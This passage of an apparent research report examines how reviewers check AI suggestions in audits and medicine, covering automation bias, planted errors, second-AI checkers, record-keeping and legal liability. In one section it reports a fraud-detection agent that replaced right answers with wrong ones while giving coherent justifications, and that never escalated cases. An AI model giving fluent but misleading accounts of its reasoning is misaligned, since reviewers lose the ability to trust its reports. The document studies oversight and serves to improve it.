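### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation should help if checking it is easier for the reviewer than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. An explanation such as "Clause 4.2 gives the start date" meets the condition because the reviewer only has to read that clause. Three paragraphs on why revenue risk is moderate would probably not help, because the auditor would have to assess the risk to know whether the reasoning is sound.

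Written reasons can even do harm. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on decisions about tutoring and found that the AI's written reasoning made them more likely to go along with its wrong labels. Highlighting within the text had no clear effect. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not change how often people used wrong verdicts but reduced checking. Of the participants who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83 per cent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who also read an explanation.

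The format of the AI's advice seems to matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This may be because specialists can disagree with a particular step in the reasoning but find nothing to refute in a list of plausible alternatives.

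A fluent rationale is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave an AI agent 60 simulated payments that were hard for a conventional fraud model to classify, half of them fraudulent. The agent could consult the model's score, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. It classified 39 payments correctly, while the model alone classified 43 correctly. The agent departed from the model's answer in eight cases. In six of those, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one and gave a coherent written justification each time.

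One fraudulent payment went to an account that had received money from nine different senders. In its rationale, the agent called the model's fraud score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but cleared the payment because the payment closely resembled a legitimate one. Sharma did not show these rationales to reviewers, so nobody knows how many they would have persuaded.

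A confidence score is shorter and can direct attention, if it is higher when the tool is right. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which displaying a model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree. But people also respond to scores unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones, and participants still used 63 per cent of high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of low-certainty ones. An audit firm should check during certification that such scores track accuracy before it displays them.

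### Forced pauses and questions

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for steps that interrupt quick acceptance. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. A tool might delay its suggestion, or prompt the reviewer to explain why the suggestion could be wrong.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) compared three such forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did. They were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, though this group presumably needed less help than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in the same line of research, people tended to find the most effective designs the most frustrating.

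Results were less encouraging in a task closer to a risk rating. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The measures failed most clearly among people who were less inclined to think hard.

When an auditor accepts an important rating, a firm might reasonably ask one hard question, such as what evidence would justify a higher rating. A ten-second pause on each of 1,000 dates would add nearly three hours, and staff would soon learn to wait without checking.

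### Planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Airport security services do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener noticed, then tells them the image was fake. An audit firm could alter some of the tool's dates in a copy of the file, and remove some flags from contracts the firm already knows are higher risk.

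The results also give an estimate of how many errors remain. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 per cent. If the same reviewer also corrects 30 of the tool's real errors, the tool probably made about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), which would leave about 20 in the file.

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. For a reviewer who catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. A firm can therefore measure a team or an office fairly well, but should be cautious about ranking individuals.

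The estimate also fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Suppose a firm plants only swapped digits, but the tool's real errors mostly involve the rules on when a lease begins. Suppose also that its reviewers catch each kind as often as the workers in the emissions experiment did: 82 per cent of swapped digits and 31 per cent of errors that depend on a rule. After 30 corrections, the firm would use the 82 per cent rate to estimate that about seven errors remain, whereas the 31 per cent rate gives about 67.

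Creating useful test errors takes a lot of work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set was too easy to reveal differences between the systems. Better errors took several rounds of revision and involved deleting passages as well as altering them.

Planted errors may improve the check as well as measure it. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that those who had seen a decision aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. Jeremy Wolfe's group had shown that people miss rare objects in luggage images. The group later reduced the misses with short bursts of practice in which the objects were common and people got immediate feedback. An auditor who has confirmed hundreds of correct dates might benefit from the same kind of practice.

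The firm has to remove every planted error before anyone relies on the file, which is a good reason to use a copy. It should also tell staff that it runs these tests, since an auditor who discovers a secret test may reasonably resent it.

### Answering for the method or the result

Whether accountability makes people more careful depends on what they have to answer for. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants in a flight simulation that they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The others were accountable for something else, such as their response speed, or for nothing. Those accountable for performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. A junior auditor whose manager asks mainly about hours is more like the other participants.

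A firm can judge a reviewer by the result or by the method used to reach it. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people judged better when they expected to explain their method, but not when they expected to answer only for the outcome. But in a longer test reported in 2017, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for sound method. They had randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months, and the gap grew over time.

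The forecasters learned how events turned out, but auditors rarely learn whether a risk rating was right. A firm can hold a reviewer accountable for getting dates right, because someone can recheck a sample, but for ratings it has little choice but to examine how the reviewer reached them.

Judging auditors by results can also punish good work. In a 2016 experiment, Joseph Brazel and colleagues found that audit supervisors gave lower ratings to sceptical auditors whose extra work had uncovered no misstatement. If an auditor tests 60 flagged contracts and 20 turn out to be false alarms, a supervisor who counts only the findings may consider those 20 tests wasted, even though the auditor did nothing wrong.

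### Reading the contracts without flags

In the 1,000-contract example, testing the 60 flagged contracts clears the 20 false alarms but finds none of the ten higher-risk contracts that the tool missed. Adding pauses or explanations to the flags does not help find those ten.

To find any of the ten, the auditors have to read some of the 940 unflagged contracts. If they draw *n* of them at random, the chance of missing all ten is roughly

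(1 − n/940)^10

With 240 contracts this is about 5 per cent. For auditors who don't know that there are ten missed contracts, the last column of the table gives the largest number that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, if they find none in the sample.

| Unflagged contracts read | Chance of meeting at least one of the ten | Average number found | Missed contracts still plausible after a clean sample |
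|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48% | 0.6 | 44 |
| 120 | 75% | 1.3 | 21 |
| 240 | 95% | 2.6 | 10 |
| 470 | 99.9% | 5.0 | 4 |

At 20 minutes per contract, reading a sample of 240 takes 80 hours, four times as long as reading the 60 flagged ones. On average, the sample includes fewer than three of the ten contracts the tool missed, so it is more useful for testing the tool than for correcting its output. If an auditor finds one missed contract, there are probably several more, so the auditor should ask why the tool missed it, look for others like it and perhaps lower the threshold for flags.

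Reading the contracts that scored just below the tool's threshold finds more of the missed ones than reading at random. Suppose six of the ten missed contracts are among the 100 that scored just below the threshold. Reading 60 of those 100 gives a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and finds between three and four on average. It can't find the other four, which the tool scored as safe. It also gives no fair estimate of how many contracts the tool missed in total, so some contracts should still be chosen at random.

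A simulation of American food-assistance payments shows why firms should not drop ordinary review altogether. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewing only AI-flagged cases with combining flags and ordinary review. When the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, 21 jurisdictions met their target with flags alone and 27 with the combination. When it flagged 60 per cent of those errors, the figures fell to 17 and 25. Ordinary review found some of the errors the AI had missed.

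Sampling works here because the contracts form a fixed set, like the documents in a lawsuit. But Williams notes that a single AI-written brief is not a sample of anything. Likewise, an auditor with one AI-drafted memo has no unflagged items to sample.

### Cases the tool refers to a person

A tool can also pass doubtful cases to a reviewer, as the FRC's contract tool does. This focuses reviewers' limited attention, but it doesn't direct them to errors that neither the tool nor a rule around it flags as doubtful.

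Sharma's fraud agent could escalate any of its 60 cases but never did. Sharma then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with a fairly decisive score from the fraud model. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But the agent made 21 errors in total, so the rule would have missed 19, most of them because the agent and the model agreed. Sharma also designed the rule after seeing the results, so it might do worse on new cases.

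This suggests that a firm should set the conditions for referral in advance rather than leave them to the agent. The firm also needs to review a sample of the unreferred cases, for the same reason as the 940 contracts.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can read every item, including those that no reviewer has time for. Suppose one from a different supplier reads the 940 unflagged contracts, finds six of the ten higher-risk ones that the first tool missed, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The auditors would read 53 contracts and find six higher-risk ones. A random sample of 53 would include one about half the time.

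Using two tools works better when they miss different errors. In Litvak's test, 11 AI systems looked for 100 errors in ten papers. The best found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. Running the same model three times did not find more, so a firm gains little by running the same checker again.

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

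Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The best model cost about 30 cents per paper, although one specialised commercial tool cost around $50. Reviewers' time is a bigger concern, because the best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were valid. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did check this for a different AI reviewer of scientific papers. The AI reviewer reported 316 mistakes, of which 263 (83 per cent) were genuine. It also found 60 per cent of 90 planted errors.

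Omissions are hard for a model to detect because the question "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing to compare. Fox and colleagues had found that AI checkers performed close to chance at detecting missing facts in clinical notes. They tried rewording the instructions, combining eight answers and having software optimise the prompt, but none of this produced a usable check. The best of their eight basic designs flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with a missing fact and 6.5 per cent of complete notes.

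Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25 per cent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of complete notes. A cheaper version caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 notes had omissions, the cheaper version would catch 37 of them, miss 63 and wrongly flag 56 complete notes.

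The same method should suit contract summaries. The checker would list the contract's obligations before seeing the summary, then look for each one in the summary. A firm would have to test this on its own documents, because the thresholds that Fox and colleagues set on their test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial products.

A second AI may also help by showing the reviewer where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the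 other half. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial does not show which of the two additions produced it. A green light on a wrong answer could also do harm, as confident wording does.

### What a record of the check should contain

A second reviewer or an inspector can judge a check only if the file shows how the first reviewer carried it out. For example, if a tool rates the risk in revenue as moderate and the auditor raises it to high, the file needs to show how the auditor reached that rating.

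| Entry | Example | What it lets a later reader test |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestion | Moderate; the tool's version and inputs | Whether a mistake began with the tool or the reviewer |
| The reviewer's own view | High, entered before the suggestion appeared | Whether the reviewer relied on the tool |
| Evidence opened | The new sales bonus plan and eight unflagged contracts | Whether the reviewer looked beyond what the tool supplied |
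| Time spent | 25 minutes | Whether a real check was possible |
| Decision and reason | High, because the plan rewards sales booked before the year end | Whether the reason fits the evidence |

The entry most often missing from files is the reviewer's own first view. Without it, nobody can tell whether an auditor who accepted "moderate" relied on the tool or already thought so. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use a first answer: how often people switch to the AI's answer, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the AI's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and their first answer. In the earlier bad-debts example the weight is one half, but nobody could calculate it from a file that left out the auditor's own figure of £16 million. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even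 when the first view is recorded, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI if that view matches the advice.

The list of reasons should let reviewers admit that they deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's reading. When they changed the category, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A file that recorded only the final category would not show whether a reviewer had looked again or had been reassured by the AI.

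It should also be clear what nobody examined. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied audits of AI shopping assistants, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The 71 testers often accepted an AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Four specialists who would use such reports wanted to know what the audit had covered, how each finding was reached and whether they could reproduce it. To show what they covered in the contracts, the auditors would list the unflagged ones they read and state how they chose them and how many they left unread.

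Firms can learn more by comparing records across many cases. Sharma read the stored transcripts and found that the fraud agent repeatedly gave too much weight to similar past cases. A partner who saw only one transcript might have found the reasoning unusual but acceptable.

### The risk of box-ticking

One objection is that staff will keep good records without checking carefully. They can leave a contract open while they answer emails, or paste the same reason into 50 entries. If managers set a minimum time per item, staff will wait longer before clicking but won't check more carefully.

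Williams describes a similar problem in New York's courts. The courts' rules and guidance call for evidence about how often AI tools fail, but that evidence does not exist. They prescribe training, checklists and careful review instead. Where a judge adopts the state's model rule, a lawyer's signature certifies that the review took place, but not what share of the tool's errors such a review catches.

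Logs alone are better at exposing a missing check than at proving a good one. A reviewer who had a contract open for three seconds can't have read it, but one who had it open for ten minutes may still not have taken it in. A firm can make the logs more useful by comparing them with reviewers' results on planted errors. If reviewers who open the source catch far more of these errors than those who don't, it is worth continuing to log whether the source was opened. If the time spent makes no difference, the firm could stop recording it.

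The firm can also limit the burden on reviewers. Software can automatically record which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. If a written reason takes a minute, 1,000 of them take nearly 17 hours, while reasons for only the important ratings and 50 randomly chosen dates take about an hour. The firm should choose those 50 from both accepted and overridden dates, because otherwise overriding still takes more effort than accepting.

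### Which remedy suits which suggestion

A reviewer can check an extracted date against its source, so the most worthwhile step is to show the source and any amendments beside the date. Firms can then plant errors to measure what share reviewers catch, provided some of those errors depend on accounting rules. A second AI can compare every date with its source and pass disagreements to a person. Long explanations and compulsory pauses do little to improve the check.

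Each flag should come with a short reason that the auditor can test, such as an unusual refund clause. Auditors should also read a random sample and a targeted selection of the unflagged items, preferably with a second tool that works from the contracts rather than from the first tool's list. The firm can remove some flags on purpose to test whether auditors would notice a missing one.

The most suitable remedies for a risk rating are an independent view, a demanding question and a discussion of the method with someone more senior, though there is little direct evidence for them. Planted errors help less, because experienced auditors may disagree about whether a given rating is wrong. A firm can plant a clear contradiction, such as a low risk rating for revenue at a company whose sales director has just admitted to backdating contracts. Catching it would show that the auditor had read the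 file, but not that they could tell a moderate risk from a high one.

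## Who is liable when an error gets through

When an error gets past every reviewer, anyone whose finances or health it harms may sue, and a regulator may punish the professionals for poor work. The professional and the firm are usually held responsible, and the company that supplied the tool rarely is. Courts have decided many cases about invented legal citations but very few other disputes about AI suggestions in professional work, so lawyers are mostly predicting how older rules will apply.

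### How a negligence claim works

Suppose the tool in the 1,000-contract example misses ten higher-risk contracts, and the company reports £3 million of profit that it has not earned. It pays its shareholders a £2 million dividend out of that profit, runs short of cash and fails. Its liquidator, who gathers money for the creditors, sues the audit firm. In England the liquidator has to establish five things:

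1. Duty: the firm had to take reasonable care to protect the company.
2. Standard of care: a reasonably competent auditor would have done certain work.
3. Breach: the firm did not do that work.
4. Causation: with that work, the company would probably have avoided the loss.
5. Loss: the company lost money in a way that an audit should guard against.

A company that sues its auditor can easily show that the firm owed it a duty of care, because it hired the firm. A bank that lent money after reading the accounts would find this harder to show. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) the House of Lords held that auditors do not normally owe a duty to people who buy shares in reliance on the accounts, and courts usually treat lenders the same way.

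The standard of care depends largely on what other professionals do. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 medical case, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of peers would have acted the same way. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject the peers' practice if it has no logical basis. In *AI liability in healthcare*, Browne Jacobson expects courts to apply both tests to clinicians who relied on AI advice.

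In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the auditor had wrongly advised the society that it could use an accounting treatment that kept swings in the value of certain contracts out of its results. When the mistake came to light, the society closed those contracts at a loss of about £32.7 million. The Supreme Court held the auditor liable because its advice was meant to protect the society from that risk, but halved the damages because the society's managers had been careless.

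The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, considered how these rules apply to AI in a legal statement of July 2026. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), it concluded that existing law is sufficient. A professional could be negligent by failing to investigate or test a tool, to understand its limits, or to maintain appropriate human oversight. The statement does not bind the courts. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) notes that the Taskforce acknowledges a lack of precedent.

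### Would a careful check have helped?

Causation may be the liquidator's biggest problem. The court asks whether there was a more than 50 per cent chance that competent work would have prevented the loss. Suppose the auditors read none of the 940 unflagged contracts, and the expert witnesses agree that a competent auditor would have read 60 at random. Reading 60 would have given a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten missed contracts, so on these figures the liquidator loses even though the auditors were careless. If the experts say 120, the chance rises to 75 per cent and the liquidator wins, provided that finding one would have led the auditors to the rest.

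A real court would have more than random draws to consider. It might learn, for instance, that one of the ten was the company's largest contract, which any competent auditor would have read.

A firm whose reviewer carelessly missed an error can argue that a careful review would not have prevented the loss, if the firm's own tests show that even careful reviewers miss most errors of that kind. But a liquidator suing the firm could use the same tests to argue that the firm was negligent to rely on a check it knew did not work.

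The Taskforce doubts that AI makes causation harder to prove than other complicated evidence does. It expects experts to rerun prompts and vary the inputs to see how a tool reached its output, which is only possible if the firm has kept the inputs and can still run the same version. Where several parties carelessly contributed to the same harm, a claimant may not have to show that any one of them was decisive. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why this exception could not apply to AI. It might help a claimant when a junior, a manager and a vendor all made mistakes.

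### Discipline without a loss

To penalise an auditor, a regulator only has to show that the auditor broke professional standards. LBC's *EY and partner fined £1.2m over Made.com accounting failures* reports that the FRC fined EY £1.197 million and the engagement partner about £49,000 over the audit of an online furniture retailer that later collapsed. The auditors had relied on management's forecasts without challenging them enough. EY pointed out that the FRC had not suggested the accounts were wrong. By the same reasoning, a regulator could fine a team that accepted an AI tool's risk rating without challenging it, even if the rating was right.

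The National's *Audit firm fined $100,000 by Abu Dhabi's ADGM regulator* (2026) reports a similar case from October. After an inspection, the regulator fined an audit firm $65,000 and the individual in charge of the audit $35,000. Among other failings, the file held too little evidence that this individual had been involved. A partner who approves AI-drafted papers with a click could easily leave too little evidence of involvement as well.

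In December, Prickett (2026) reported in *UK auditors of defunct Greensill Capital fined $922,000* that a mid-sized British firm and one of its partners had been fined for 23 "serious and pervasive" breaches. None of these three decisions depended on AI output, nor did any other known audit enforcement decision up to early December 2026. The EY case concerned accounts for 2021, and Greensill failed that year, well before language models were used in audits. Investigations take years, so the first decisions about today's tools may not appear until near the end of the decade.

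Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI*, expect the FRC to ask firms under investigation why they chose a tool, how they tested it, how far the team used it, how the team reviewed its output and why it trusted the results. Firms usually choose and test tools before an audit begins, so an investigation into one bad audit may spread to the firm's whole system for approving tools.

Medical cases may reach the civil courts sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against the English health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

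### Invented citations and a refunded fee

The clearest cases so far involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer researched an injury claim against an airline using ChatGPT, which invented several cases. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after the court questioned them.

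England's High Court dealt with two such matters together in *Ayinde* (2025). One was a housing claim against the London borough of Haringey, in which a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI improperly, but the court referred her to her regulator. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, in which 18 of the 45 citations were invented. The court referred him as well, and warned that in future it would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken steps to prevent such errors.

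These sanctions did not require proof that a client had lost money. They concern the kind of suggestion that is easiest to check, so they are a poor guide to how a judge would treat an auditor who accepted a plausible but wrong risk rating.

Deloitte Australia's 2025 case concerned a contract to write a report on welfare penalties for the Australian government, for about A$440,000 (US$290,000). The report cited works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a judge. Deloitte corrected it, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The case shows that a large firm's internal review can miss invented sources. In *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, Germer (2026) treats recent failures of this sort at large firms as evidence of deep problems with AI in auditing, but Deloitte's report was consulting work, and no auditor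 signed an opinion on it.

Organisations that blame the tool have had little success. According to the law firm Sidley, a federal court in New York ruled in May 2026 on the American government's use of ChatGPT to sort grants. The court held that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT", the tool it had chosen.

### The partner, the firm and the vendor

| | If the audited company sues | Discipline | Main protection |
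|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement partner | Seldom pays personally, because the company normally sues the firm | Fines or loss of the right to sign audits | The firm's insurance |
| Audit firm | Pays for its own negligence and that of its staff | Fines and orders to improve | Insurance, or a cap that shareholders have approved |
| Vendor | Usually has no contract with the company | None from audit regulators | Exclusions and caps in its contract with the firm |

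Under the British Companies Act 2006, a partner who signs an audit report by name takes on no extra civil liability by doing so. The signature mostly identifies whom the regulator will question.

The same Act stops an audit firm from excluding liability to the company it audits, and lets it limit that liability only if the shareholders approve and the limit is fair. An AI vendor has much more freedom to limit what it owes the firm. Suppose the vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, say £150,000. If the firm has to pay £2 million for the dividend, it can recover at most £150,000 from the vendor, and insurers or partners bear the other £1.85 million. An English court can strike out an unreasonable cap in a vendor's standard terms, but it is less likely to do so for a large audit firm with its own lawyers. Jones and Highley expect vendors to rely on such terms and think liability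 is unlikely to shift to vendors, though no court has tested this.

The firm might instead ask a court to make the vendor contribute. Under English law, it can do so only if the vendor is also liable to the audited company for the same damage. A vendor could plausibly be liable in a hospital case, such as the Taskforce's example of a health service trust that has to compensate a patient for a faulty diagnostic tool and then seeks a contribution from the developer. This is much less likely in an audit, because the vendor has usually promised the audited company nothing, and English law seldom allows negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant has assumed responsibility to the claimant.

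Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions an exception for developers who create a "source of danger", and suggests that continuing software updates could support a duty of care. The largest audit firms are harder to classify because they build their own tools on another company's model, and so act partly as developers. Jones's *The risks and rewards of AI*, an article from the law firm RPC, reports that the English accountants' institute wants more clarity on the boundary between developers' and users' responsibilities.

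Insurance can spread the cost of an error, but a policy may not cover errors involving AI. Browne Jacobson warns that insurers drafted most healthcare policies before the current use of AI, and that many do not mention it. Some insurers now expressly exclude or cover it. An audit firm whose policy does not mention AI may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

### Why product liability rarely helps an audited company

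Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product is liable for certain harms even if it took every care, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In Britain, however, the Taskforce thinks that software supplied without a physical product will mostly fall outside the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient whose tumour grew because a defective diagnostic tool missed it could claim against the tool's maker, even if a radiologist had also been careless. But the patient would have to prove the defect, and one missed tumour does not show that a tool is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

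The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the failed company in the example, its shareholders and its bank could recover nothing under it. The new rules therefore leave the audit firm's liability unchanged.

### The four outcomes in law

| | Reviewer followed the suggestion | Reviewer overrode it |
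|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was right | No loss and no claim, but possible discipline if nobody checked | Liable if no competent auditor would have rejected it on the evidence at the time |
| Suggestion was wrong | Liable if a competent check would probably have caught it | Not liable for the tool's error, but possibly for a wrong replacement |

The *Bolam* test will often protect an auditor who followed a wrong AI suggestion that most peers would also have followed. But it protects only practices that responsible professionals would defend, and a lapse does not become such a practice because many people share it. In the mammography experiment described earlier, most radiologists went along with wrong AI categories, yet an expert witness could hardly tell a court that this was the accepted method. The defence would be far stronger if the profession had considered the matter and settled on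 a method, such as checking one date in ten when a tool has passed certain tests.

Even if the reviewer did everything a competent person would, the firm may not have. Perhaps it set the flagging threshold too high, or used the tool on contracts unlike those it was tested on. The liquidator would then have a claim against the firm without needing to criticise the junior. If the firm was careful too, the company may have to bear the loss, because an auditor promises a careful audit, not a correct one. Hospitals are in a stricter position. Mishcon de Reya explains that they owe patients some duties they cannot delegate, so they may be liable for harm caused by an AI tool even if they were careful in allowing its use.

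An auditor who overrode a correct suggestion has a different problem, because the file contains the warning. In principle the court should ignore the outcome and ask whether the auditor had good enough reasons at the time. If the tool flagged a contract and the auditor cleared it after tracing the invoices and finding proof of delivery, the auditor may have a sound defence even if that proof was forged. An auditor who wrote "normal business complexity" without opening the contract has almost no defence. In audits under the new American rules, that would also breach the duty to investigate flagged items.

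*The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations* (Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviews a series of studies and finds a robust tendency for judges and jurors to evaluate an auditor's decision more harshly once they know it ended badly.

### When not using a tool becomes a breach

The Taskforce also considers cases in which a professional could be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes one of its examples, an auditor who does not use AI to look for anomalies and fraud in a business with a very large number of similar transactions that people could not practically review one by one. Another example is a radiologist who does not use a highly effective cancer-detection system that was available at a reasonable cost.

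These examples assume that the tool works, that the firm can afford it, and that a competent peer would have used it. *Augmentation or erosion?* holds that medical AI has not yet reached that point, and that failing to use it is therefore not yet negligent. The two positions are compatible because the Taskforce describes strong cases, while the review describes the present average.

A profession cannot postpone the duty for ever by being slow. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs at the time had them. The judge, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula in another case. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

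B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss and P is the probability of that loss without the precaution. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P should be the size of the reduction. Suppose an AI tool adds £30,000 to the cost of an audit and lowers the chance of missing a £4 million fraud from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is £40,000, so the firm should use it. If it lowers the chance only to 1.5 per cent, the saving is £20,000 and the firm may reasonably do without. English judges weigh similar factors but do not use the formula.

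A court applying it would need to know how much the tool improves detection, but in 2024 Britain's six largest audit firms had no formal measure of this. Smaller firms have a further defence for now, because what is standard at KPMG may not be standard at a firm with five partners. Jones and Highley describe a growing gap between the six largest firms and the rest of the market, much of which is waiting before it commits to AI.

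Jurors may come to expect advanced data analysis before the profession does. *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023) summarises an experiment in which auditors had approved a company's internal controls. Jurors considered auditors who had tested a traditional sample more negligent than those who had used advanced data analysis.

### What mock jurors decide

Judges decide professional negligence cases in England, but juries often decide them in the United States. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 1,350 American adults considered the case of a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.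 Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report repeating the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added Germans, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

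| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Every group judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But a doctor who rejected advice to give an unusual dose, and gave the standard one instead, gained no clear protection. In the American samples, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Attitudes may have changed as people became used to AI, although differences between the samples could also explain the drop. Unlike a real jury, the participants heard no rival experts and did not deliberate.

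In these scenarios, doctors erred either by accepting the machine's wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice. People were therefore more forgiving of the first error than the second, at least when the advice was conventional.

Radiologists face a similar pattern. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it. When both had missed it and participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, a third sided with the patient. A lawyer defending a reviewer would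 therefore want the tool's error rates in evidence, which the firm can supply only if it has measured them.

The same team then varied how the radiologist had read the scan. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the results for 282 participants. In both versions, the AI flagged the bleeding and the radiologist dismissed the flag. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the flag already in view, 75 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with the flag.

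The error was identical, so participants were rewarding the procedure of deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion. Yet in the Milan mammography study, that procedure made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed wrong advice. A firm could adopt it and look better in court without catching many more errors.

### Jurors and auditors

Early experiments on auditors' liability used software simpler than AI. In *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995) gave American judges a case in which an auditor's decision aid had failed to isolate an error. Judges blamed the auditor more for using the aid only in part, but no less for using it fully. In 2002, Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton presented actual jurors with a hypothetical audit lawsuit. Jurors held an auditor who overrode a highly reliable aid more responsible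 than one who had no aid, and held an auditor who followed the aid's wrong advice less responsible. When the aid was unreliable, the auditor's actions made almost no difference.

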